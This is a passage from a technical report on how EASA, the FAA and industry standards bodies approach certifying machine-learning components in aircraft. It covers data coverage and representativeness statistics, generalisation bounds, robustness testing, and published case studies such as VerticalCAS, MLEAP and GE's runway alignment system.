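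The number of cells grows quickly with the number of ODD parameters. If the ODD for a network that works on camera images has ten parameters, such as distance, sun angle and rainfall, and each has five bins, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. Each image falls into exactly one cell, so a million images can fill at most 10.2 per cent of them. Real collections will fill fewer, since most flights take place in ordinary conditions. Using two bins per parameter reduces the total to 1,024 cells, but drizzle and a downpour may then share a bin. EASA ties the number of bins to the granularity that each parameter requires, which the applicant has to justify.

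For the evaluation of the trained model, EASA sets an easier requirement in Objective LM-16, which is to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Ten parameters with five bins each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bins, which makes 1,125 combinations in total. One image covers 45 of them at once, so fewer than a hundred well-chosen images can cover them all. However, these tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet surface and a dirty lens, because a company could test every pair of these conditions without testing all three together.

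Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) measured coverage on aviation data in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They used VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. They divided the relative altitude of the two aircraft into 100 bins, the pilot's own vertical speed into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 cells. Although there were ten times as many rows as cells, the data filled only 6,455 cells, or 3.4 per cent, because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD.

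The researchers then removed cells that they considered irrelevant. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or 53.3 feet a second. They count a vertical separation below 100 feet as a conflict. With *t* seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the present separation in feet is at most

*h*(*t*) = 100 + 53.3 *t*, up to the ODD's limit of 1,500.

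With ten seconds left, every cell above 633 feet is removed. A second cut removed encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. This cut is harder to justify, because an aircraft descending away from another can level off and climb back. The two cuts left 76,416 cells, of which the data filled 2,001. Coverage fell to 2.6 per cent because the cuts removed more than two-thirds of the filled cells.

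In practice, this work gives engineers a list of empty cells, which they can turn into new simulations. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains one data point, and they describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. A filled cell shows only that someone tried the system there, so the system may still have given the wrong answer.

Cells suit parameters that engineers can measure. For images and sound, EASA mentions principal component analysis, which compresses each data point to two or three numbers so that engineers can plot the whole set and look for gaps. Some gaps may not show in the plot, because points that differ only in the discarded directions overlap. EASA expects applicants to combine several methods case by case. It says that most cases will need extensive expert work, partly because applicants seldom have reliable information about how the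 phenomena they want to capture are distributed in the ODD.

### Representativeness: comparing proportions

To compare a data set's proportions with the intended ones, known as the target distribution, EASA suggests standard statistical tests for parameters such as altitude or time of day. One of them is the chi-squared test. The engineer sorts the data into bins, works out the number *E* that the target distribution predicts for each bin, and compares it with the observed number *O*:

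χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*, summed over the bins.

A large χ² value is evidence that the data do not come from the target distribution. Suppose the company behind the display expects 4 per cent of transmissions to be noisy. With two bins, noisy and clear, the usual limit for χ² is 3.84. A set of 200 recordings with 12 noisy ones, where the target predicts 8, gives χ² = 2.1 and passes. A set of a million recordings with 41,000 noisy ones, where the target predicts 40,000, gives χ² = 26 and fails. The larger set fails even though it is much closer to the target, with 4.1 per cent of its recordings noisy compared with 6 per cent in the smaller set. For the network described earlier, which makes one error in 20,000 clear transmissions and one in 1,000 noisy ones, the larger set's extra noise raises the overall error rate only from 0.000088 to 0.000089.

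The same problem appeared in a second DLR study. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied the chi-squared test to their 1.97 million rows. The simulations had spread the time to closest approach almost evenly over its range, and the data still failed when the researchers tested them against an even distribution. They therefore abandoned the test in favour of two measures of how large a mismatch is. Cramér's V, in the form they use, is √(χ²/*n*), where *n* is the number of data points. In the example of the noisy recordings it is 0.10 for the small set and 0.005 for the large one, which puts them in the right order. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

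D = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*),

where *P* is the share that the target assigns to a bin and *Q* the share in the data. It is zero for a perfect match and grows when the data are thin where the target expects many.

For relative altitude, the data occupied about 90 per cent of the bins, but D was 1.04, and the researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure. Most of the simulated encounters lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, whereas in the target they were spread across 2,800 feet either way. A data set can therefore be nearly complete for each parameter taken separately and still be badly unrepresentative. The researchers rate their Cramér's V of 0.17 as good, but this seems inconsistent with their own formula, which gives a value well above their failure threshold of 0.4 when the data are so much more concentrated than the target.

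An applicant who compared measures after seeing the results could report only the more favourable one. EASA anticipates this and advises applicants to decide first what the chosen technique must achieve, so that they don't justify it after the fact. But Issue 02 sets no thresholds for either measure, and Stefani and colleagues describe their own thresholds as engineering guidance.

The target distribution is a weaker point than the choice of statistic. The DLR procedure takes it from real operational data if there are any, and otherwise from reference simulations, physical reasoning, or expert knowledge and existing standards, in that order. In the case study the researchers relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, because real data take time to obtain. A mismatch between the data set and the target could therefore mean that either the data or the experts' assumptions are wrong.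 The procedure also examines one parameter at a time, so the display's recordings could pass with the right shares of noisy transmissions and fast speakers but no fast speakers in noise.

According to EASA, tests on a few parameters may be too shallow for high-dimensional data such as images, since nobody can list every background a camera might see. EASA's 2020 study with Daedalean describes one alternative, a distribution discriminator, which is a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. Engineers can verify the discriminator without labels by checking that it returns a high probability for data sets known to come from that distribution and a low one for data sets known not to.

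The company could test its discriminator on unlabelled recordings from European routes and then on others from North American airports. If the probabilities differ as they should, it can use the discriminator on its training and test data sets. But the company also chooses the examples that do not belong, so a discriminator that easily separates American from European controllers may still fail to flag recordings from a new type of European radio.

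### Labels and the separation of the test data

Individual data points can also be wrong. EASA's list of errors to look for covers errors already present in the source, errors introduced by sensors or by reliance on a single source, and errors people make when cleaning or labelling the data. It asks for special attention to labels because they are the "ground truth" for the model. Objective DM-02 requires labels to satisfy the DQRs, and EASA expects the applicant to create, refine and review written instructions for the people who label the data. A company that contracts out the labelling must still set the quality the contractor has to achieve. It must also be able to reproduce every operation it performs on the data.

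For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test data set to share no data points with the training and validation data sets. This requirement is weak, since even neighbouring video frames would meet it. Ideally, the test data are real, with synthetic data for conditions that are hard to reach, such as the edge of the flight envelope. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate another model.

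Using a test data set can also compromise it. If a company tests twenty versions of a network and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test data set, and the company may then need a new one. For the display, this could mean another round of recording and labelling by licensed controllers.

### Generalisation bounds

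Objective LM-04 asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is a probabilistic limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to develop it. Write *E*in for the error rate on the training data and *E*out for the rate to expect in operation. The generalisation gap is *G* = |*E*out − *E*in|, and a bound has the form

P(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ.

Here ε is the largest gap that the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated chance that an unlucky choice of training data makes the gap larger. EASA gives an example from the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, in which

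ε = √( ( *d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ) ) / *n* ).

In this formula, *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension of the family of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The VC dimension measures how much the models can memorise, and for neural networks it tends to grow with the number of weights.

If *d* is one million, *n* is 100 million and δ is 0.05, then ln(2*n*/*d*) = ln 200 = 5.30, so the first term in the numerator is 5.3 million and the second is only 3. Dividing their sum by *n* gives 0.053, and the square root of that is 0.23. A display that made no errors on 100 million training examples could therefore still get 23 per cent of clearances wrong without violating the bound. To bring the bound down to the 0.01 per cent allowed by the safety requirement in the earlier example, the company would need about 2.2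 × 10¹⁵ recordings, which at three seconds each is some 200 million years of audio.

Large networks may still perform well on new data despite this result, because the bound has to hold for every model in the family and every possible distribution of inputs, including ones that no aircraft will meet. EASA accepts that for large models such bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data", and hopes for sharper ones. For now it points to bounds that engineers can obtain in testing. These do not depend on the complexity of the model, but they require a large test data set as well as the training data. Objective LM-14 requires the applicant to use the test data set to verify the bound it proposed under LM-04.

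The simplest such calculation is for a series of tests without failures. If a network fails with probability *p* on each input, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, however many weights it has. For *p* = 0.00001, this falls to 5 per cent at *n* = 299,572. About 300,000 tests without a failure therefore give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. For the display's limit of 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 tests are enough, or about 47,000 if one of them fails.

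Both probability calculations assume that the examples are independent draws from the conditions of real operation, and that their labels are right. Small departures matter a great deal:

- If one transmission in 1,000 comes from conditions absent from the test data, the network could fail on all of them. The 300,000 successes then limit the overall failure rate only to about 1 in 1,000.
- If the recordings come in batches of ten that always succeed or fail together, 300,000 recordings are worth 30,000 tests.
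- If one label in 100,000 is wrong, which is the limit set earlier for the display, 300,000 labels contain three wrong ones on average. Even a perfect network would then have only a 5 per cent chance of finishing with no recorded failures.

Engineers can deal with part of the last problem by listening again to every recording on which the network seems to fail, but they are much less likely to recheck those on which it seems to succeed. If the network has learned a mistake that the labellers made consistently, its wrong outputs will match the wrong labels and count as passes.

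Counting cells requires no probability theory, but the count is evidence about behaviour only under the same two assumptions, that the images are realistic and that they are correctly labelled. An artificial image of fog fills the fog cell even if it doesn't resemble what a camera sees in fog, and a wrongly labelled image also fills a cell.

Proposed Issue 03, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August, reorganises these objectives. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that Issue 03 splits LM-04 into one objective to meet before training and another to meet afterwards. It also reports that bounds from statistical learning theory are still too loose to meet the first objective for large networks. An applicant can meet the second by checking every input if the inputs form a finite grid and the right answer at each point is known, but this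 is impossible for radio speech.

### Tests against requirements

Objective LM-09 requires the applicant to measure the trained model's performance on the test data set and pass the result to the safety assessment. Objective LM-10 adds requirements-based tests, in which the tester designs cases for each written requirement. EASA also wants an analysis confirming that the cases cover every requirement.

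These tests can reveal errors that random sampling misses. Suppose controllers correct an altitude in mid-transmission once in every 50,000 clearances. A test data set of 30,000 recordings would probably contain no such correction, in which case the network could mishandle every one without affecting its score. A tester who reads a requirement about corrections will record several on purpose, but someone has to have written that requirement first.

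Even with good requirements, the method is weaker for the network than for conventional software. The tester of the altitude alert could try differences of 199 and 201 feet because the requirement set the boundary at 200 and the code behaves consistently on each side of it. No requirement defines the boundary between sounds that mean "one eight zero" and sounds that mean "one six zero". Ten successful tests with corrected altitudes show only that the network handled those ten, so engineers need a statistical argument to extend that result to other cases.

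### Stability and robustness

EASA separates resistance to ordinary disturbances from resistance to adverse conditions. It calls the former stability and the latter robustness.

Objective LM-11 concerns the stability of training. Engineers replace some of the training examples, add noise or wrong labels, or start from different initial weights, and see how much the model changes. If two training runs on nearly the same recordings produce displays that differ on many clearances, the company has reason to distrust both.

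Objective LM-12 concerns the stability of the finished model throughout the ODD. For example, if engineers add a faint hiss to a recording of "climb flight level one eight zero", the display should still show 18,000 feet. The disturbances should match the size of those the aircraft will meet within the ODD, and the tests should cover edge and corner cases as well as normal ones.

Objective LM-13 covers robustness. Engineers test the model under difficult conditions within the ODD, such as snow or fog for a camera, and on inputs from outside it. They also look for adversarial cases, which do not follow from any requirement but may disturb the model's behaviour. EASA suggests searching for these cases with optimisation algorithms that imitate an attacker. Engineers can then add what they find to the training data and retrain the model.

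Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible disturbances, because three seconds of the display's audio consist of 48,000 numbers and a disturbance may alter any of them. With formal methods, a computer can sometimes prove that no disturbance up to a given size will change the output. But EASA finds these proofs limited, for now, to local evaluations, which cover only inputs close to a particular one, so a proof for one recording of "one eight zero" does not carry over to another controller's voice.

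A large part of the reason is the amount of computation required. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so the time taken by every known general method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. It puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, the simple units that make up a network.

The company repeats much of this work on the inference model. It now runs the requirements-based tests on the target hardware, with the real sensors or representative connections to them. When it checks the data a second time, under DM-08, it also reassesses the ODD, so engineers who discovered an important condition during testing can still add it then.

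### What the MLEAP project found

When EASA wrote Issue 02, it expected many of the missing methods to come from a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). The European Union funded the project, which, according to EASA, ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1,457,400. Three French organisations did the work: Airbus Protect, a risk management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, which makes software for checking neural networks. The MLEAP Consortium published its results in *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), which expresses the consortium's opinion and does not bind EASA.

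The work had three parts, on the quality of data, on generalisation, and on stability and robustness. For data quality, the researchers reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and identified over fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They tried promising methods on small data sets, then on larger ones that they knew well, and finally on three aviation applications:

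- A speech-to-text system transcribed air traffic controllers' instructions in several accents, including French and Chinese. The target was to get no more than 10 per cent of words wrong.
- An inspection system looked for dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft. The target was 95 per cent accuracy.
- A set of networks reproduced the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

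The targets illustrate the MLEAP Consortium's warning of a large gap between experimental scores and what an industrial system needs. The consortium asks how a system's errors are distributed when it scores 95 per cent. If 950 of 1,000 damaged areas are dents and 50 are lightning strikes, a system that finds every dent but misses every strike still scores 95 per cent. A 10 per cent word error rate is just as hard to interpret, because the errors may be lost greetings or wrong digits in the altitude.

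The researchers obtained useful results on data quality for tables and images, but no method was enough on its own. Most of the available tools measure something related to quality, such as how similar two samples are, and none could isolate the effect of even a few of the fifteen factors. The consortium calls the information from these tools "fuzzy" and says it needs rigorous expert analysis.

It also describes a trade-off between completeness and representativeness. Developers must include extra examples of rare conditions for a model to learn them, but the data then no longer match the proportions of real operation. For the test data, at least, the company can correct for this by measuring the error rate separately in each condition and weighting the results by how often the condition occurs, as in the earlier calculation for noisy radio. It still needs a reliable estimate of those frequencies,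 so a smaller version of the distribution problem remains.

The findings on generalisation are more encouraging than the VC calculation suggests. The researchers obtained precise bounds for networks of moderate size, which supports the expectation that performance on the test data set will persist in service, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. The consortium also warns that some measures derived from the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so an engineer who relied on them could choose the worse network. It recommends supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and a close analysis of errors. Two attempts to reduce the effect of unbalanced data on the ACAS Xu networks did not clearly improve generalisation.

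The researchers compared statistical, formal and empirical methods for checking stability and robustness. Statistical methods are comparatively easy to apply and suit most of the properties, but they need carefully prepared data, and no sample can cover all of a large input space. Formal methods give stronger guarantees, but mostly near particular inputs. Empirical methods include field trials and asking people to judge whether each output is acceptable, which helps when nobody can list all the correct answers in advance. The consortium has less confidence in empirical methods and suggests they may suit low-criticality applications. It recommends combining methods to cover as much of the input space as feasible.

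Nearly every step therefore still needs expert judgement. Experts choose the bins and the target distribution, decide which measure fits the data, and interpret the result. This need not be a defect, since validation in aviation has always depended on experts. But two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same data set, and EASA has not said how it would choose between them.

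The cleared-altitude display would depend on judgement more than most applications. The researchers tried to assess the speech data using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network produces to summarise each recording, but the results didn't help. They think existing methods cover classification systems reasonably well and transcription systems much less well. The company would still need controllers and pilots to listen to its recordings to find out whether they are complete.

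## What the FAA's 2024 roadmap says about learned behaviour

EASA published objectives before it had approved any learned component. The FAA started later and chose to gain experience from individual projects first. In 2022 an advisory committee urged the agency to draw up a plan, because companies had no agreed way to show that a learned component was safe. That June the FAA hired a chief scientific adviser on machine learning, a post that Trung Pham holds. The agency began writing its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in May 2023 and officially released it in August 2024, according to Pham (2024) in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. The Air Current reports that the agency had already quietly released it at a meeting of specialists on 24 July. The roadmap's 31 pages contain principles, research questions and planned dates but, unlike EASA's Concept Paper,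 no numbered objectives for an applicant to meet.

### Adequate rules, inadequate guidance

The FAA separates its regulations from the guidance on how to comply with them. The rules on intended function and failures do not prescribe how to build a system. The FAA applied them when software first entered aircraft designs, and it expects them "to be adequate" for learned components too.

The roadmap takes a different view of the guidance for software and complex hardware, which depends on tracing each part of a design to a requirement. Code coverage, a usual measure of testing, also stops working for neural networks, because the figure would be the same for a good network and a useless one. Testers of conventional software record which parts of the code their tests have run. The altitude alert has one branch that switches the warning on and another that leaves it off, so a single test cannot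 reach both. In a neural network, nearly every weight takes part in every calculation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that one test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage.

The FAA also wants engineers to treat AI as "an algorithm or computer, not as a human", because people who talk about a system as a colleague may lose track of who is responsible for it. The system designer and the developer remain responsible for meeting the requirements, so the company that makes the cleared-altitude display could not excuse a wrong altitude by saying that the network had learned it.

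### A component that is its own specification

The altitude alert's lowest requirement, the comparison of |*h* − *s*| with 200, was detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it. For a learned component, where the links to higher requirements "are broken", the FAA says that "[t]he lower-level requirements are the learned AI implementation". This means that the network itself is the most detailed statement of what it should do.

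Taken literally, that sentence makes one of the usual checks meaningless. A tester gives the trained model *M* an input *x* and compares the output, *M*(*x*), with the output that the lowest-level requirement calls for. If that requirement is also *M*, the tester compares *M*(*x*) with itself, and every network passes, even one that outputs 16,000 feet for the spoken words "one eight zero". This consequence, which the FAA does not spell out, explains why nobody can establish Correctness for a learned component at the lowest level. The comparison needs a standard outside the network, and the nearest written one is the requirement one level up.

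That requirement now has to specify more, because training a network replaces the last few steps of refinement, each of which a reviewer could have judged, with a single large step. For example, "The constituent shall output the assigned altitude within three seconds" would be a reasonable requirement if engineers were going to refine it further. If it is the last requirement before training, it must also define what counts as an assigned altitude, or the labels will determine that instead.

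The trained model does make a good specification for the software that runs it. The FAA uses this in a two-step strategy for developing methods of compliance:

1. Engineers treat the model as a mathematical function and assess that function.
2. They implement the function in software and hardware, which the FAA describes as "entirely traditional".

In the second step, engineers compare the output of the code on board, *C*(*x*), with *M*(*x*). The two can differ if, for example, a company stores the weights with fewer digits so that the network fits on the aircraft's computer. Suppose the model gives 18,000 feet a score of 0.501 and 16,000 feet a score of 0.499 for a noisy transmission. A rounding error of two thousandths could reverse the order. The check is worthwhile, but code that passes it will still reproduce the model's mistakes.

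Even this step may be less traditional than the FAA suggests. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft international standard for learned components assumes that engineers have to assess whether the implemented model matches the trained one after integrating the software and hardware items, because they cannot verify the match by examining each item separately.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. The FAA asks how to assure that a learned network performs as expected and that the surrounding system mitigates unexpected deviations. It leaves the answer to future guidance but suggests extensive stress tests of the item, followed by tests of the system and the aircraft to study failures.

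### Learned AI and learning AI

The two-step strategy works only if the function stays the same after engineers have assessed it. The FAA therefore distinguishes learned AI, which developers train offline and then leave unchanged, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It chose these names over "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

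A company can assess learned AI as part of the design. After approval, the aircraft's existing programme for continued operational safety monitors it in service. As under EASA's guidance, the company may retrain the display's network on the ground, but each version needs its own safety assurance. Frequent updates would let the company correct mistakes quickly, but a lengthy assessment of each one would delay the corrections. The FAA wants future methods to keep the safety assurance work for a revision proportionate.

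Nobody can assess every version of a learning AI system, because a new one may appear during a flight. The applicant would have to show that the learning process is safe. For instance, a display that adapted to one controller's voice might get worse at recognising other voices. The FAA thinks learning AI may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification, and gives it lower priority. In 2024 the FAA expected methods for learning AI to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. It hoped to have methods for highly critical learned AI, harmonised with other authorities, in three to five years.

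### No procedure for an operational design domain

Unlike EASA's guidance, the FAA's roadmap does not tell applicants to define an operational design domain (ODD), and the term appears nowhere in the text. The closest instruction is that the developer of learned AI must consider "the range of operating conditions" that the product will meet during its life. The FAA does not say how to divide that range into parameters, how to record dependencies between them, or how to derive data requirements from them.

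The roadmap gives one example of a range that a developer might draw too narrowly. A system that monitors pilots' health might work better for some ethnicities than for others because of bias in its training data. The designer must show that the system performs its function "across the entire community of pilots". The conditions therefore include differences among people, as in EASA's example of accents.

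The FAA treats the larger problem as unsolved. Its research topics include whether a designer can "adequately describe the environment in which the system will operate" and whether the designer can define performance requirements and constraints that are good enough to make the integrated system safe. The FAA planned to assess testing strategies and system-level requirements by the end of 2025. In its procedure for defining an ODD, EASA assumes that the designer can describe the environment adequately, at least for the less critical functions it will accept.

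The mistaken impression may come from the FAA's later dealings with industry, where the term does occur. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has described six characteristics of a trained model at technical meetings and expects applicants to write requirements on them for each system. One of the six is behaviour. The model's output counts as intended behaviour for inputs inside its ODD and as unintended behaviour for inputs outside it.

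This definition is odd because it can count a wrong output as intended behaviour. If a controller clearly says "one eight zero" under conditions inside the ODD and the display shows 16,000, the wrong altitude meets the definition. The FAA has to catch the mistake through a different characteristic, precision, which measures how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data used for modelling. Another characteristic, data completeness, requires these data to cover all valid inputs, and its stated purpose is "to define the intended behavior". The labels in the data therefore determine what behaviour is intended within the ODD.

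### The case for the overarching properties

Where the usual guidance does not fit, the FAA suggests the three overarching properties as a "conceptual framework" from which applicants could build arguments, with rigour that matches the risk. It considers the properties promising and is running case studies on them with NASA and companies. They suit this purpose because they let applicants choose their evidence. All three refer to a record of intended behaviour, so applicants still need a good one.

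The FAA calls innocuity the "largest challenge for AI". It doesn't directly explain why, but its discussion of failure analysis gives part of the reason. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. The FAA warns that with a learned component they may not identify the anomalous behaviour, and that some of it may not be "even identifiable". One of its planned studies was to collect known types of aberrant behaviour by the end of 2025, so that designers could allow for them.

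Whether Innocuity is harder than Intent depends partly on how one classifies a mistake. Suppose the display shows 18,000 after a controller says "expect flight level one eight zero". If the written requirements exclude such announcements, the network has violated them and lacks Correctness. If the requirements don't mention them, the output is surplus behaviour with a harmful effect, which is a failure of Innocuity. But an expert could also say that the requirements should have covered the phrase, which would make it a failure of Intent. An agency that takes the requirements as given will tend to see a failure of Innocuity. Adding a sentence to the requirements turns the problem into one of Correctness, which engineers can test, so improving the requirements is often the easier remedy.

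The FAA is interested in runtime assurance for behaviour that nobody can foresee. In this arrangement, conventional software monitors the learned component's output and restricts it or switches to a backup. The agency asks why the backup is not the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. A company would have to answer that the learned component does something useful that the backup cannot. For the display, a simple monitor could reject altitudes above the aircraft's ceiling, but it could not tell whether the correct altitude was 16,000 or 18,000.

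### Two published case studies

The FAA paid for a team led by GE, the American engine and avionics manufacturer, to apply the properties to neural networks. The team's reports are research and do not state FAA policy. The first, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), concerns a battery that must power an aircraft's flight recorder for about ten minutes if the normal supply fails. Two networks estimate how far the battery has aged and how much charge it has left, so that maintenance crews can run fewer test cycles. The team rates this application level D.

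Its argument for Intent has four premises: the requirements address every constraint that stakeholders have set, the requirements can be verified, the development data contain no malicious inputs, and the component handles unusual inputs properly. The team considers the development data "analogous" to low-level requirements, which reviewers do not usually examine for level D software, so it drops the premise about malicious inputs for this battery. It still wants a reviewer to check that a separate data set, used to qualify the networks, represents the operating conditions. The analogy is convenient, but it relaxes the review of the data that determine what the networks learn.

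The team cannot separate the required parts of a network from the surplus ones, so it argues for Innocuity indirectly. Engineers identify every way in which the component could contribute to a hazard, then write requirements that mitigate each one. The team concludes that if the component meets those requirements, no part of it can have an unacceptable impact. Paul and colleagues call this an "ad-hoc solution", and its weak point is that engineers must not miss any hazard contribution. The team proposes ways to support the argument's premises but leaves much of the evidence for later work. Using battery data from a public NASA collection, it trained the network for remaining charge on one battery and tested it on three others. This is a useful demonstration, but the sample is small for a fleet of aircraft.

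The second study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), is more ambitious. It considers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the line, *d*, and the angle between its nose and the line, θ. A flight management computer uses these estimates to steer. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the team assigns the system level A, well above what EASA will accept at first.

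For the example network, the team used existing simulator images of one aircraft type on one runway, 179,327 for training and 26,396 for testing. A version trained only on afternoon images had an average squared error of 3.3 on afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. Training on all conditions reduced the night-time error to 15.7, still more than four times the error on afternoon images. The company could not judge whether 15.7 is good enough from a requirement that only listed "night" among the conditions.

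The team's example requirements do not settle this either. The network-level requirement is to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway when the network receives a suitable image. It sets no maximum error and does not mention *d*. The team describes its low-level requirement as notional and leaves its quality outside the study, so it would be unfair to treat these examples as a finished specification. But they show how much a plausible requirement can omit when a network implements it directly.

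Choices made in training fill such gaps. The model's creators minimised the combined squared error of the two outputs. If the training gave the outputs equal weight in metres and degrees, an error of one metre in *d* counted the same as an error of one degree in θ. An aircraft one degree off course moves about 1.7 metres sideways for every 100 metres it rolls, so a pilot might well consider the angle error more serious. The choice of weighting isn't recorded in any requirement. The 2023 report makes the general point that a training metric is only a proxy for "the true intent", and that a model can do well on the metric while departing from the intent.

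The low-level requirement in the second study applies to the data instead of the network's output. The training images must include all known variations, apart from deliberate attacks, that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Paul and colleagues call this a derived requirement because they wrote it to address a hazard and could not trace it to a higher-level requirement. Their new argument for Intent also covers the development data, which must suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. This is close to EASA's position, although the team reached it by starting from the overarching properties.

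The argument for Innocuity changed as well. The team accepts that a network may answer wrongly on a normal image it has never seen, and that a requirement on the network cannot prevent this. It therefore allows other parts of the system to mitigate the error. In the example, the flight management computer must announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This helps if the networks make different mistakes, but if worn runway paint causes the same error in all three, their outputs will agree and the computer will announce nothing. Three networks trained on similar images could easily share this weakness, so the applicant would need evidence that their errors are independent.

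Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete. They also leave open how to define an unusual input for a camera, quantify a network's failure probability, and test efficiently whether data are representative. They cite other applications, including work by Späth and colleagues on three machine-learning systems. The GE studies show that engineers can write the arguments in an orderly form, but not yet that anyone can support one for a level A network.

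### Planned guidance and the first issue paper

The FAA intended to turn experience of this kind into policy gradually. Its main planned documents were as follows.

| Document | Purpose | Date planned in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | To ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss it with the FAA early | Draft by the end of 2024 |
| Policy memo | To list points for the FAA and an applicant to consider in each project | Draft by the end of 2024 |
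| Certification position papers | To record settled policy for particular uses of machine learning | Early 2026 |
| Advisory circulars | To give general guidance, harmonised with other authorities | None |
| Industry standard for learned AI | To describe an agreed method of safety assurance | None |
| Industry standard for black-box validation | To judge some learned components by their inputs and outputs alone | None |

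By December 2026 there was little public sign of the FAA's part of this programme. The agency's web page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts as of its last update on 28 September. Its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* listed three drafts with December deadlines, on equipment makers' compliance systems, amateur-built aircraft and experimental certificates. Neither page includes final documents or drafts whose comment period has closed, so the policy statement and memo may exist in some form. The GE report of July 2026 still relied on the 2024 roadmap for the FAA's position, and described the overarching properties as a basis the agency was considering.

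The most definite result is an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant agree on how to handle a problem that existing guidance does not cover. It serves much the same purpose as EASA's Certification Review Item. Collins Aerospace used the process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Its existing algorithm needed a lot of computation, and a compact neural network could do the same job with less. Since the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, the function is at level D.

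Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence. Collins first gave the FAA a paper on the network's design and intended use, including its ODD. The paper also detailed the training data and process and gave the results of tests against the network's requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The network still had to meet all the assurance requirements for its level.

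Collins deliberately chose an easy case. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel the aim was to test the path to certification, which took more than a year of work with the FAA. The network replaces an algorithm, so engineers can calculate what it should recommend and compare that with its output. The case shows that existing rules can accommodate a neural network. It is less useful for a function such as "locate the runway", for which no earlier algorithm supplies the right answer.

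### The joint standard

Applicants would prefer one method that both authorities accept. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards organisation, has been working on one since 2019. The document, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, would do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for software. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, and only up to assurance level C, so an applicant whose safety assessment requires level A or B could not use it.

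Much of the draft resembles EASA's guidance, including the ML constituent, the W-shaped process and the idea of learning assurance. Engineers set system-level requirements for performance, data quality and the development process, then pass the relevant ones to the constituent and define its functions and logical architecture. They set quality criteria for the data, choose how to collect and prepare it, and divide it into training, validation and test sets. In a separate validation process, they check whether the constituent's requirements are correct, complete and suited to their purpose. They then verify the data sets and the trained model against those requirements before moving to the existing standards for software and hardware.

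This separates the two meanings of validation and gives Intent a definite place in the process. The presentation is less careful when it calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", because meeting a threshold shows safety only if the threshold measures the right thing.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's current working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE expects the supporting information and the use-case report, which many applicants will need to apply the standard, in June 2027.

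Both authorities are on the committee, but each has reservations about the draft standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking under the AI Act. It also wants the document to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to reflect a wide range of industry experience. The FAA objects more fundamentally that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers produce a model and too little on evaluating the installed model. The FAA's six characteristics are meant to correct this. Besides behaviour, precision and data completeness, they cover expected error, confidence in the output, and the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input.

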